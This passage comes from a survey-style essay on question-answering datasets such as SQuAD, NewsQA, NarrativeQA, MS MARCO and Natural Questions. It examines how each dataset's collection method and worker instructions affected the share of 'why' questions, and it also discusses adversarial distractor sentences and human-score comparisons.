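Kaushik and Lipton suspect that automatic production is part of the problem. Researchers can generate a cloze dataset by program, and others can build on it, without anyone spending many hours reading the items. People who write questions by hand have to look at each one. On SQuAD, which crowdworkers wrote, a network with an F1 of 79.1 on complete items dropped to 4.0 with the question alone and 14.8 with the passage alone. Part of that drop comes from the format, since a network can hardly copy the right words out of a passage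 it doesn't have.

### The case for toy tasks

Weston and colleagues called bAbI a set of "toy tasks" and had defended the idea in advance, mainly by arguing that such tasks make errors easier to diagnose. A question in MCTest may require a program to work out what a pronoun refers to, make a deduction and apply common sense, and when it answers wrongly, nobody can tell which of these it failed to do. Weston and colleagues wanted each bAbI task to work like a software test, which checks one function in the simplest possible way.

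The bAbI paper also argues that large collections of real text push researchers towards simple models, because a simple model with a lot of data tends to beat a more elaborate one with less. Artificial tasks were meant to show what the simple models couldn't do. According to the paper, a program that fails a bAbI task will probably fail at real tasks that need the same reasoning, but a program that passes all 20 isn't necessarily close to understanding language. The paper says the tasks should complement real data and cannot replace it.

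Hermann and colleagues were more sceptical of artificial worlds. They used real news because they thought many earlier systems developed in such worlds had failed to carry over to real language.

Weston and colleagues hoped that both success and failure on a task would give unequivocal feedback. Failure still does, more or less, but Kaushik and Lipton's results make success less informative. Success on task 20 doesn't show that a network can work out why someone did something if another network can get full marks without seeing the question. *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016) notes that hand-written algorithms can also answer bAbI perfectly. Weston and colleagues had expected people to try this but considered it irrelevant, because they wanted to know what a program could learn from examples.

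Researchers still use bAbI for controlled experiments. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) uses all 20 tasks and says, much as Weston and colleagues did ten years earlier, that the small vocabulary suits systematic testing but may limit how far the results generalise.

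## SQuAD, NewsQA and NarrativeQA: questions written by crowdworkers

After CNN/Daily Mail and bAbI, several research groups returned to questions written by people, but now wanted tens of thousands of them. MCTest had cost about $1 per question, partly because its workers also wrote the stories and the wrong options. SQuAD, NewsQA and NarrativeQA avoided most of that work by using existing texts: Wikipedia articles, CNN reports, and books and film scripts, respectively. Crowdworkers wrote the questions for all three, but Dzendzik and colleagues found that the share starting with "why" was 1.4% in SQuAD, 0.1% in NewsQA and 9.8% in NarrativeQA.

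### Five questions in four minutes

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly picked 536 of the 10,000 most prominent articles in the English Wikipedia, as measured by the links between articles. They split the 536 articles into paragraphs and dropped any under 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs on subjects from musical celebrities to abstract concepts.

SQuAD's crowdworkers lived in the United States or Canada and had each completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks. They saw one paragraph at a time, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. They were paid $9 an hour, and the recommended pace was four minutes per paragraph. At that pace, a worker who wrote five questions earned 60 cents and had 48 seconds for each, including reading time. An on-screen prompt described three or four questions as "worse" than five and encouraged hard questions, though the pace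 left little time to think of any. At these rates, all 107,785 questions would have cost about $14,000, or 13 cents each, before fees.

Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each question set aside for tuning and testing programs. Rajpurkar and colleagues then scored one person's answer against the others, as if a program had given it. The first human score on SQuAD was 77.0% exact match and an F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches arose because people highlighted different amounts of text, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

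### What fits in the smallest segment

The prompt told workers to highlight "the smallest segment" that answered the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues then used software to sort the answers by type. They also compared people with a simple statistical program of their own:

| Answer type | Example | Share of answers | Program's F1 | People's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 October 1512 | 8.9% | 72.1 | 93.9 |
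| Other number | 12 | 10.9% | 62.5 | 92.9 |
| Person | Thomas Coke | 12.9% | 56.2 | 95.4 |
| Location | Germany | 4.4% | 55.4 | 94.1 |
| Other named thing | ABC Sports | 15.3% | 52.2 | 92.6 |
| Common noun phrase | property damage | 31.8% | 46.5 | 88.3 |
| Adjective phrase | second-largest | 3.9% | 37.9 | 86.8 |
| Verb phrase | returned to Earth | 5.5% | 31.2 | 82.4 |
| Clause | to avoid trivialization | 3.7% | 34.3 | 84.5 |
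| Other | quietly | 2.7% | 34.8 | 86.1 |

Numbers and names make up just over half of the answers, and common noun phrases bring the total to 84%. Clauses, the form reasons usually take, account for under 4%.

The instructions probably explain much of this. A date or a name is easy to spot in a paragraph, and where it starts and ends is rarely in doubt. A reason may take up a whole sentence, and the worker has to decide how much of it is essential. People agreed with each other less on clauses than on dates, which suggests this decision is harder.

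A worker can also ask about a cause more quickly by choosing one that the paragraph names in a word or two. For example, "What causes precipitation to fall?" has the one-word answer "gravity", but a full sentence would be a more natural answer to "Why does precipitation fall?" A preference for short answers can therefore reduce the number of questions about reasons and shift some of the rest from "why" to "what".

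Workers could still highlight a clause that answers a why question, such as "to avoid trivialization," which states a purpose. SQuAD has nearly 1,400 why questions, about half the number of questions of all types in MCTest.

### Questions that repeat the passage

Rajpurkar and colleagues asked workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. But the workers had the paragraph in front of them, and some changed its wording very little. One worker read that the Rankine cycle "is sometimes referred to as a practical Carnot cycle" and wrote the question "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?"

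*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) measured how much this repetition helps a program. Its method adds up the words that each sentence shares with the question, giving rarer words more weight, and picks the sentence with the highest total. The method found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD questions. A similar method in Deep Read, which simply counted shared words, had found an acceptable sentence for only 28% of the Remedia questions. SQuAD's paragraphs are shorter than Remedia's stories, so there are fewer sentences to choose from. But when Trischler and colleagues joined paragraphs into passages of about 40 sentences, the method still succeeded 71% of the time.

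Word matching works when a question repeats the words of the sentence that answers it. The answer to a why question is often in a neighbouring sentence instead, an assumption built into Quarc's rules. Few SQuAD questions require a program to look beyond one sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 of them and found that only 13.6% did.

### Adding a misleading sentence

A program that relies on shared words should be easy to mislead with a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by adding one such sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the procedure is as follows:

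1. Software alters the question so that a statement based on it won't answer the original. It replaces some words with their opposites and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The software takes a false answer of the same type as the correct one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
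4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar. Three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

Another passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", and one of the better programs of the time correctly answered "John Elway". Then Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The program changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the new sentence gives a different number, names a different game and doesn't mention anyone's age.

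Jia and Liang tried 16 published programs on 1,000 questions. In a milder version of the test, they added one of the approved sentences at random. In a harsher version, they tried every approved sentence and kept whichever led to the worst answer. The F1 scores were:

| | Original passage | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 programs, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
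| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The milder version gives the fairer comparison, because the harsher one keeps the worst of several attempts and so also counts people's ordinary mistakes. In the milder version, people lost about 3 points and the programs about 29. Jia and Liang studied four of the programs more closely under the harsher version. When the added sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one, these programs took the wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

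The programs were also less likely to be misled by the added sentence when a question repeated the passage's wording. For the program that gave the answer Jeff Dean, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. When a question shared these words, the right sentence probably matched it at least as well as the added one did.

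Jia and Liang then retrained one program on passages with added sentences, and its F1 on the harsher test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the added sentence at the start of the passage and used different false answers, the score fell to 39.2. The program had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers, not to read more carefully.

### Unanswerable questions and the human score

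Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in the passage, so a program can choose the most promising words without checking whether they answer the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) removed this shortcut by adding more than 50,000 questions that the passage doesn't answer, which crowdworkers wrote to resemble the answerable ones. On the combined dataset, SQuAD 2.0, a program also has to recognise when to give no answer. A strong network with an F1 of 86 on the earlier version, SQuAD 1.1, got only 66 on SQuAD 2.0.

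The new questions made guessing riskier, but they hardly changed the mix of question words. In the survey's count, why questions make up 1.4% of both versions, while when questions fall from 6.3% to 6.1% and where questions from 3.8% to 3.6%.

Programs had passed the human score on SQuAD 1.1 by October 2018. *BERT* (2018), which introduced Google's language model of that name, reports an F1 of 93.2 for a combination of networks, against 91.2 for people. The best earlier system scored 1.5 points lower than BERT, so it must already have been slightly above the human score. On SQuAD 2.0, programs had passed people by June 2021. Stanford University's leaderboard lists a program from that month with an F1 of 93.2, against 89.5 for people.

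These scores don't show that the programs understood the passages better than people did. The human score measures how closely one worker's highlighting matches another's, and most of the original mismatches were about how much text to highlight. A program trained on tens of thousands of examples can learn where SQuAD's workers usually stopped highlighting, while a person answering a few questions doesn't see enough examples to learn this.

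### NewsQA: a headline and a ban on "why"

Trischler and colleagues at the Montreal company Maluuba wanted fewer questions that a program could answer by matching words, so they didn't show the article to the people writing the questions. They collected 12,744 CNN articles with the script that Hermann and colleagues had written for CNN/Daily Mail, and divided the work among three groups of crowdworkers.

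The question writers saw only the headline and the summary points, and wrote up to three questions per article. Trischler and colleagues rejected questions that repeated too much of the summary. A second group read the full article and highlighted the answer, or reported that there was none. Each question went to two or three of these workers on average. For the 43.2% of questions on which no two of them agreed, a third group chose among their answers.

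NewsQA contains 119,633 questions. For 9.5% of them, the workers agreed that the article contained no answer. Some unanswerable questions are to be expected when writers haven't read the article, and Trischler and colleagues wanted them because they hoped to capture curiosity. After seeing a summary that said several women would jointly receive the 2011 Nobel Peace Prize, one worker asked "Who were the prize winners?", as a reader of the headline might. NewsQA's questions are still crowdsourced, but its writers were closer to people seeking information than SQuAD's were.

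Hiding the article reduced the overlap in wording. The word-matching method that found the right sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD questions did so for only 35.4% of NewsQA questions. Trischler and colleagues also read 1,000 questions from each dataset and judged that 33.9% of the NewsQA questions required inference or facts from several sentences, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD.

NewsQA has only about 120 why questions because its question writers were told not to write them. One rule in their instructions, which Trischler and colleagues reproduce in an appendix, was "Do not write 'how' nor 'why' type questions", on the grounds that the answers are not short. The instructions allowed questions with "how many", "how much", "how long" and "how far". The workers seem to have complied, since in the survey's count how questions about amounts and ages make up 5.9% of NewsQA and all other how questions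 only 0.9%.

This rule is easy to overlook. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) write that NewsQA's workers were told only that short phrases had to be enough to answer the questions. That was the rule's purpose, but the rule itself went further. A reader who doesn't know about it could easily take the 0.1% as evidence that people who read the news rarely wonder about reasons.

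In the summary points of the instructions' example, the journalist Fareed Zakaria says that John McCain "did not put country first" in choosing Sarah Palin. The rule excluded the obvious follow-up question of why Zakaria thinks so. The sample questions are instead about where Palin is from, what McCain's choice was and what the meeting was about.

The ban didn't keep the answers especially short either. Clauses such as "trampling on human rights" make up 18.3% of the answers in NewsQA, about five times their share in SQuAD. NewsQA's extractive answers could therefore have given reasons, but the writers weren't allowed to ask for them.

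### NarrativeQA: questions about a story the writer has not read

Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, hid much more text from their question writers. They worked at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and some had helped create CNN/Daily Mail. They wanted questions that a program couldn't answer from a single sentence, so they used whole stories. About half were books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older works, and the rest were film scripts. They paired each of the 1,567 stories with its Wikipedia plot summary. The summaries average about 650 words and the stories about 60,000, though the longest story has over 400,000.

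Each crowdworker read a summary, but not the story, and wrote ten questions with answers. The workers were told to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary. The researchers asked for a variety of questions about characters, events, "why this happened, and so on". They discouraged yes/no questions and used software to prevent copying from the summary. Workers answered in their own words and could use a single word, a phrase or a short sentence. Several workers wrote about each story, which gave about 30 questions per story and 46,765 in all.

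One NarrativeQA question about the film *Ghostbusters II* is "How is Oscar related to Dana?" In the summary, Dana has had a son, Oscar. In the script extract that Kočiský and colleagues quote, a man makes faces at a baby called Oscar and tells Dana, "That's a good-looking kid you got there, Ms. Barrett," so a reader has to infer the relationship. Only 30% of NarrativeQA's answers appear word for word in the story, so an extractive format would have excluded most of the questions as written.

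In the main task, a program has to answer from the full story. In an easier version it gets the summary. Since answers can vary in wording, Kočiský and colleagues used several scores, including ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. The networks of 2017 couldn't process a whole book at once, so a search program first picked out some 200-word extracts. The results on ROUGE-L were:

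| | With the summary | With the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Network that copies a stretch of text | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Network that picks words one at a time | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Network that sees only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| People | 57.0 | not tested |

Given the full story, the better network only slightly outperformed one given no story. The network that copied text did far worse on stories than on summaries. Kočiský and colleagues suspected this was because the questions came from the summaries and shared little wording with the stories.

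Questions that begin with "why" make up 9.8% of NarrativeQA. Kočiský and colleagues also sorted 300 questions by meaning and found that 9.4% asked for a reason. The two figures come from different parts of the dataset, but they suggest that counting first words is a fairly accurate way to measure why questions here. Workers who could answer in a full sentence had less need to turn a why question into a what question.

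### Which difference mattered

The three datasets differ in several ways that could affect the mix of questions:

| | SQuAD | NewsQA | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that programs read | Wikipedia paragraph | CNN article | Book or film script |
| What the question writer saw | The same paragraph | Headline and summary points | Plot summary |
| Answer | Shortest possible extract | Extract | Worker's own words |
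| Instruction about "why" | None reported | Forbidden | Suggested |
| Why questions | 1.4% | 0.1% | 9.8% |
| When questions | 6.3% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Where questions | 3.8% | 7.1% | 7.5% |

The share of when questions in each dataset probably depends a lot on its texts. Wikipedia is full of dates, whereas a plot summary may not contain any. But NarrativeQA has more questions involving time than its 1.6% share of when questions suggests. In the sample of 300 questions, about 15% concerned something connected with an event, or happening before, during or after it. Questions can also ask directly for a time without starting with "when", as in "In what year did Rogers awaken from his deep slumber?"

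The instructions explain the shares of why questions better than hiding the text does. Why questions are rarest where the researchers forbade them and most common where they suggested them. Hiding the text can't explain the shares by itself, because NewsQA and NarrativeQA both hid it, yet NewsQA has the lowest share of the three datasets and NarrativeQA the highest. For NewsQA, the evidence that the instructions made the difference is close to conclusive, because the researchers explicitly ruled out the word "why" and it almost disappeared. It is harder to say why NarrativeQA has seven times SQuAD's share, because the two datasets also differ in the kinds of text and answer they use.

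Fiction may encourage why questions, as it probably did in MCTest, where they make up 12%. But in DuoRC, a dataset about film plots, they make up only 2.5%. Its design resembles NarrativeQA's, in that workers wrote questions from one description of a film and programs mostly have to answer from another. So using fiction, or hiding the answer text from the question writers, is not enough to produce many why questions. News also offers plenty of reasons to ask about, as the Zakaria example shows.

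Requiring workers to copy answers from the passage doesn't necessarily make why questions rare either. BiPaR requires extractive answers to questions about passages from novels, yet 15.7% of its questions start with "why", an even larger share than in NarrativeQA. Its answers average about six words, compared with three and a half in SQuAD. SQuAD may therefore have few why questions more because workers had to select the smallest segment, and perhaps work fast, than because they had to copy the answer. But BiPaR is also based on fiction, so it doesn't show that workers would write as many why questions about an encyclopedia.

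Dunietz and colleagues propose another explanation, that people given little guidance tend to write simple questions and skip what seems obvious. In their example story, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A program that understands the story should know why Rover came back, but a worker might not think that worth asking. The researchers cite work suggesting that readers of stories pay most attention to where things are, when events happen, and what causes or motivates them, which are the subjects of where, when and why questions. The explanation fits SQuAD, but MCTest's workers wrote many why questions with no reported instruction to do so.

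These comparisons rule out some simple explanations, but they can't show how much of the gap between SQuAD and NarrativeQA comes from the instructions, the fiction or the free answers, because all three favour NarrativeQA. Researchers would have to change one at a time to separate their effects. For example, they could give two groups of workers the same Wikipedia paragraphs and suggest why questions to only one group, or let one group answer in their own words while the other highlights the text.

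## MS MARCO and Natural Questions: questions typed into search engines

Crowdworkers' questions depend heavily on their instructions, as the near absence of "why" in NewsQA shows. Search engine users get no instructions and type whatever they want to know. Microsoft's MS MARCO contains about a million questions typed into Bing, and Google's Natural Questions contains about 323,000 typed into Google. Yet Dzendzik and colleagues found that only 1.7% of the questions in MS MARCO and 1.2% of those in Natural Questions start with "why", about the same as SQuAD's 1.4%.

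A search log contains only what people typed, so to make a dataset from it, researchers have to pick out the queries that are questions, find texts that might answer them, and pay people to read the texts and supply the answers. NIST took similar steps for TREC in 2000, but only for a few hundred questions. How the questions are picked out largely determines the mix of question types, and Microsoft and Google did this very differently.

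### MS MARCO: a million queries from Bing

For *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), Microsoft sampled queries that people had put to Bing or to Cortana, its voice assistant. A program trained on hand-labelled queries then kept the sampled queries whose users seemed to want a specific answer. It discarded the rest, including navigational queries, which people type to reach a particular website. Queries didn't need a question word to qualify, so MS MARCO includes ones like "barack obama age".

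Bing then searched the web for each question, and software extracted about ten passages from the pages it found. Paid editors read the passages, marked the ones they used and wrote an answer, preferably in full sentences. If the passages didn't contain the answer, the editors recorded that, and the question stayed in the dataset. Other editors rewrote some answers so they made sense on their own. For the query "tablespoon in cup", for example, "16" became "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup."

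The editors sometimes found the work difficult, especially on subjects they didn't know. One user asked "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", referring to a student aid programme in Ontario. According to one retrieved passage, applicants must be citizens, permanent residents or protected persons. Whether a newcomer qualifies depends on their immigration status, which the query doesn't give.

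MS MARCO's editors wrote their own answers, so they could explain a reason at whatever length it needed, whereas SQuAD's workers could only highlight the shortest possible passage. MS MARCO still has almost the same share of why questions as SQuAD, so short answers were probably not the main obstacle to them.

Bajaj and colleagues also used a program to sort the questions by the kind of answer they need. It put 53.1% under "description", 26.1% under numbers, 8.8% under entities, 6.2% under locations and 5.8% under persons. Most questions therefore needed more than a name or a number. Only 3.5% of the questions contain "where", so at least four in ten of those that ask for a place don't use the word. The "description" class includes definitions and instructions as well as reasons, so the classification doesn't show how many users wanted to know a cause. It also has no separate class for times.

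Free answers also made it hard to compare programs with people. Programs passed the human score on an early version of MS MARCO within about 15 months. For a later version, Bajaj and colleagues set a higher standard by having five of their best editors answer the same 1,427 questions and counting only the answer to each that was closest to the reference. On the simpler of two tasks, these answers got a ROUGE-L score of 0.74, while a network that copied text from the passages got 0.15. A single editor would presumably have scored lower.

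### Natural Questions: from a query to an answer

Google published Natural Questions in 2019. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, give a much more detailed account of their selection than Bajaj and colleagues do. A query became part of the dataset in six steps:

1. The query had to have at least eight words, and several users had to have typed it within a short period. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose longer queries because they are more complex and so harder for programs.
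2. It had to match at least one of five rules, which were meant to remove queries that aren't questions.
3. Google's search engine had to return a Wikipedia page among its top five results for the query. Otherwise the researchers dropped it.
4. An annotator judged whether it was a good question, before seeing the Wikipedia page. A good question seeks a fact and has an entity or an explanation as its answer. A bad one is ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a clear falsehood, after an opinion, or not clearly a request for facts.
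5. If the question was good, the annotator looked on the page for a long answer, meaning the first paragraph, table or list that contained everything needed to answer it.
6. Within the long answer, the annotator looked for a short answer, usually one or more names or other entities. The annotator could also choose "yes" or "no", or record that no short answer was possible.

About 50 annotators did this work, taking 80 seconds per question on average. They found a long answer for 49% of the questions. This includes 36% for which they also found a short answer or a yes or no, and 13% for which a passage answers the question but nothing shorter would. Questions that call for an explanation probably often end up in this last group, which an extractive dataset like SQuAD would have to leave out.

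Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the 51% of questions without a long answer because they wanted programs to learn when a page doesn't answer a question. The annotators' decisions therefore didn't affect the mix of question words, so any imbalance comes from the users or the first three steps.

The annotators often disagreed about answers, even to questions that look simple. The researchers gave 25 of them the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Fourteen chose "to the lungs" or part of that phrase, six chose something more precise, such as a phrase naming the pulmonary arteries, and five decided no short answer was adequate. Altogether they marked 11 different answers, all correct.

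This variation limits how well one person can score. A single annotator, measured against five others, got an F1 of 57.5 on short answers. Combining the choices of 20 annotators raised the score to 75.7, which the researchers used as the target for programs. Their own best program scored about 35.

### Four queries and five rules

The five selection rules rely on a program that labels the words of a query by their grammar and finds the entities in it. Two of them also use a list of categories, such as "comedian", which the researchers compiled by searching text for patterns like "comedians such as". Rules 1 and 2 apply only to certain question words:

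| Rule | What a query needs to match it | Example from Google's users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It starts with "who", "when" or "where". Next comes a form of "do", a modal verb such as "can", or a form of "be" or "have" with another verb later on. | where does the nature conservancy get its funding |
| 2 | It starts with "who", and next comes a verb other than "be". | who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s |
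| 3 | It contains several entities and also an adjective, adverb, verb or determiner (a word such as "the"). | how far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio |
| 4 | It contains a category directly after a preposition or relative clause. | american comedian on have i got news for you |
| 5 | It ends with a category and contains no preposition or relative clause. | none |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues label the last two examples as rules 4 and 5, which seems to be a mistake. The query about the comedian contains a preposition, so it can't match rule 5. Its category also comes before the preposition, which suggests that the published wording of rule 4 reverses the two.

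Four invented queries show how the selection works. Suppose that several users typed each of them:

| Query | Words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| when was mozart born | 4 | Rejected as too short |
| when do i need to renew my driving licence | 9 | Accepted under rule 1, because "do" follows "when" |
| which river flows through both vienna and budapest | 8 | Accepted under rule 3, because it has two entities and a verb |
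| why do i sneeze twice when i wake up | 9 | Rejected, because it matches none of the rules |

The river query would probably pass the remaining steps too. A search is likely to return the Wikipedia page on the Danube, where an annotator could mark a paragraph on the river's course as the long answer and "Danube" as the short one. The driving licence query might fail at the fourth step, because it doesn't mention a country and an annotator could call it ambiguous.

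The sneezing query doesn't start with "who", "when" or "where", so it can't match rule 1 or 2. It contains no nouns, so it can't match rule 3, which requires entities, or rules 4 and 5, which require categories. It would match rule 1 if it started with "when do" instead of "why do".

A why question can pass the rules if it contains the right nouns. For example, "why did napoleon sell louisiana to the united states" matches rule 3 because of its names. The rules therefore favour why questions about history and other subjects that involve names over those about everyday life. The Wikipedia requirement probably has a similar effect, since a search on sneezing may well return mostly health sites.

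### What the rules do to the mix

MS MARCO provides a useful comparison, because its selection didn't depend on particular question words. The survey by Dzendzik and colleagues gives these shares for the two datasets:

| First word | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Who or whose | 25.3% | 3.4% |
| When | 13.1% | 2.7% |
| Where | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| What | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| How, except for amounts and ages | 2.3% | 11.1% |
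| Why | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| None of the survey's question words | 23.4% | 26.6% |

Who, when and where, the three words in rule 1, start 48.5% of Natural Questions but 9.6% of MS MARCO. The share of who questions is seven times as high in Natural Questions, and the share of when questions is nearly five times as high. The rules are the most obvious explanation, but Google also excluded short queries and those without a prominent Wikipedia page. Encyclopedias are good sources for who did something, when and where, so the Wikipedia requirement in the third step would have raised these shares even without the rules.

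Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the rules as fairly neutral. They inspected queries by hand and found that the rules accept the majority of questions, apart from those that begin with "how to". But if why questions are rare to begin with, the rules could reject nearly all of them and still accept most questions. The paper doesn't give acceptance rates for each question word, which would show whether this happens.

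A rough calculation shows how much the rules could have lowered the share of why questions. If why questions passed the rules half as often as other questions, they would have made up 2.4% of the questions before the rules were applied. If they passed only a fifth as often, they would have made up 5.7%, which is still well below NarrativeQA's 9.8%.

MS MARCO's 1.7% suggests that the true figure is near the lower end. Microsoft selected these queries from Bing, not Google, by a method that didn't require names or particular opening words, and still found few why questions. Its program may have been biased against them, since it selected queries from users who seemed to want "a specific answer", and a user who asks why something happened may not seem to want one. But the rules of Natural Questions can't explain the shortage in MS MARCO. Those rules probably made why questions somewhat rarer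 in Google's data, and together with the Wikipedia requirement they made when and where questions much more common.

### BoolQ, GooAQ and TyDi QA

Three related datasets show how much the mix of questions depends on how they are collected. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, which make up only about 1% of Natural Questions by Google's estimate. Clark, Lee and colleagues (*BoolQ*, 2019) used the same procedure as Natural Questions but kept only queries that started with one of the 13 verbs that the survey later used to count yes/no questions. They then removed any question that an annotator couldn't answer with yes or no. This left 13,000 questions, and they added 3,000 from Natural Questions.

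BoolQ therefore has practically no why, when or where questions, which says nothing about how often people ask them.

When building BoolQ, Clark and colleagues noticed that search users rarely typed yes/no questions like "Was Obama born in 1962?" They suspect that people ask "when" if they want a date and use yes/no questions for more complicated matters. Many of BoolQ's questions require some inference. For example, a reader has to infer the answer to "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" from a passage about a violent storm in 1987 that caused casualties in England. In a sample that Clark and colleagues analysed, a paraphrase in the passage answered fewer than 40% of the questions.

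The questions in *GooAQ* (2021) come from Google's autocomplete. A program entered words from a fixed list and collected the suggestions. The list includes "who", "when", "where", "why" and "how", and about two dozen others, such as "should", "can't" and "is". The program also entered the beginnings of earlier suggestions to get longer ones. It collected five million questions, and the dataset consists of the roughly three million for which Google displayed a direct answer.

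The result differs greatly from Natural Questions, although both draw on Google users' queries. *GooAQ* has few "who" questions and is dominated by "how" and "what". About 2.7 million of its answers are snippets, meaning sentences Google highlights on a web page, and only 275,000 are short answers such as a number or a place. *GooAQ* suggests that autocomplete "likely reflects a natural distribution" of users' questions. That is doubtful, because the program recorded each suggestion once, however many people had typed it. The list of starting words and Google's choice of which questions to answer directly also shaped the data.

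*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) contains information-seeking questions in 11 languages, including some for which there was little data, written by annotators rather than taken from a search log. Annotators saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and were asked to write questions that the text didn't answer and that they really wanted answered. The questions only had to be loosely related to the text, so someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask "What disease did Steve Jobs die of?" A Google search then found a Wikipedia article for each question, and annotators looked for an answer there. They found a suitable passage for about half of the English questions.

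TyDi QA's annotators were paid, like SQuAD's crowdworkers, but they didn't know the answers, and the guidance didn't rule out why questions. Why questions still make up only about 1% of the English questions by the researchers' count and 0.8% by the survey's, which suggests that seeing the answer isn't what keeps people from asking why. The prompts may be partly responsible, because the opening words of an encyclopedia article usually introduce a person, place or thing, and the obvious questions about it ask for dates, numbers and names.

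The two counts differ on when and where questions, however. Dzendzik and colleagues found 20.5% when and 4.8% where questions, while Clark and colleagues report 14% for each. Dzendzik and colleagues combined two overlapping versions of the data, so they counted many questions with answers twice. That could have raised the share of when questions, if these had answers more often than others. But it can't explain the gap for where questions. They found only about 700 of these, even with the repeats, and 14% of all the English questions would be about 1,400. Clark and colleagues counted only 1,031 of the questions, which may not be typical of the rest. On either count, TyDi QA has far more when questions than MS MARCO.

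### The dispute over a "natural" distribution

Bajaj and colleagues suggest that Bing queries "may be more representative" of what people would ask an intelligent assistant than questions written by crowdworkers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue, more practically, that a program that can answer Google queries is useful to the people who type them, while a high score on SQuAD is mainly evidence that a program can answer SQuAD questions.

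Real queries are also harder to answer by matching words, because the people asking haven't seen the text. The same is true of the questions in NewsQA and TyDi QA. Clark and colleagues counted the words that each question shares with the text immediately around its answer, and found an average of 0.38 in the English part of TyDi QA and 1.52 in a set of SQuAD questions. Real queries also include unanswerable questions, which crowdworkers had to invent for SQuAD 2.0.

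Rogers and colleagues accept that questions from real use have an advantage, but they object to the idea that all questions have one natural distribution. The datasets support this objection even if "natural" refers only to Google queries. Natural Questions, BoolQ and GooAQ all use Google queries, yet who questions are the largest group with a question word in the first, almost absent from the second and uncommon in the third. A random sample of the whole log would come closer to showing what Google's users ask, but it would consist largely of queries that aren't questions.

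Another objection is that many real queries are ambiguous, which makes it hard to score the answers fairly. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from a version of Natural Questions in which programs have to find the relevant text themselves. In the two portions they checked most carefully, 51% and 56% of the questions had more than one plausible answer.

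One of these questions was "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Either date would probably satisfy a user, but exact-match scoring gives a program no credit if its date differs from the dataset's answer. Other questions, such as one about the release of "the new family guy season", have answers that depend on when the user asked. Questions that ask when something happened can be harder to score than they look, because an event can have several dates and the user may not know that.

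Google told its annotators to reject ambiguous questions, but they had to decide before seeing the Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues found that people often noticed the ambiguity only after reading one or more pages. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions whose wording is visibly incomplete from questions that seem ambiguous only to someone who knows the subject.

Researchers disagree about what to do with ambiguous questions. Min and colleagues regard ambiguity as a normal part of looking for information and ask programs to give every plausible answer, each with a reworded question that fits it. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, are more concerned about fairness. They cite a query asking in what year "the us hockey team" won the Olympics. The accepted answers are 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice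 hockey team won, but the women won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. A program scores well if its answers happen to rest on the same assumptions as the dataset's. They don't want to ban such questions, but they want researchers to state the assumptions.

Dunietz and colleagues object instead to what these datasets measure. They agree that a program should be able to answer common queries, but they argue that because the passage is chosen after the question, the question usually concerns only a small part of it. A program could find the year of a battle in a long article without understanding anything else about the battle, such as why the two sides fought. This is a good reason not to treat a high score on Natural Questions as proof of general reading ability, although Google's researchers mainly wanted to know whether programs could answer users' questions.

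The objection from Rogers and colleagues most relevant to why questions is that people ask search engines only what they expect them to handle. Bing or Google users who thought a question too complex may have asked another person, broken it into simpler queries or not asked at all. Search logs don't contain the questions users never typed, so they can't show how many of them began with "why".

Users' low expectations of search engines probably explain some of the shortage of why questions, but not all of it. More than half of the questions in MS MARCO need a description as an answer, so Bing's users clearly expected more than a name or a date. Many why questions are also no harder than the how and what questions they typed in large numbers. Some users may have typed "what causes" instead of "why". Researchers could check how much expectations matter in chatbot logs, since people who talk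 to a chatbot have more reason to expect an explanation.

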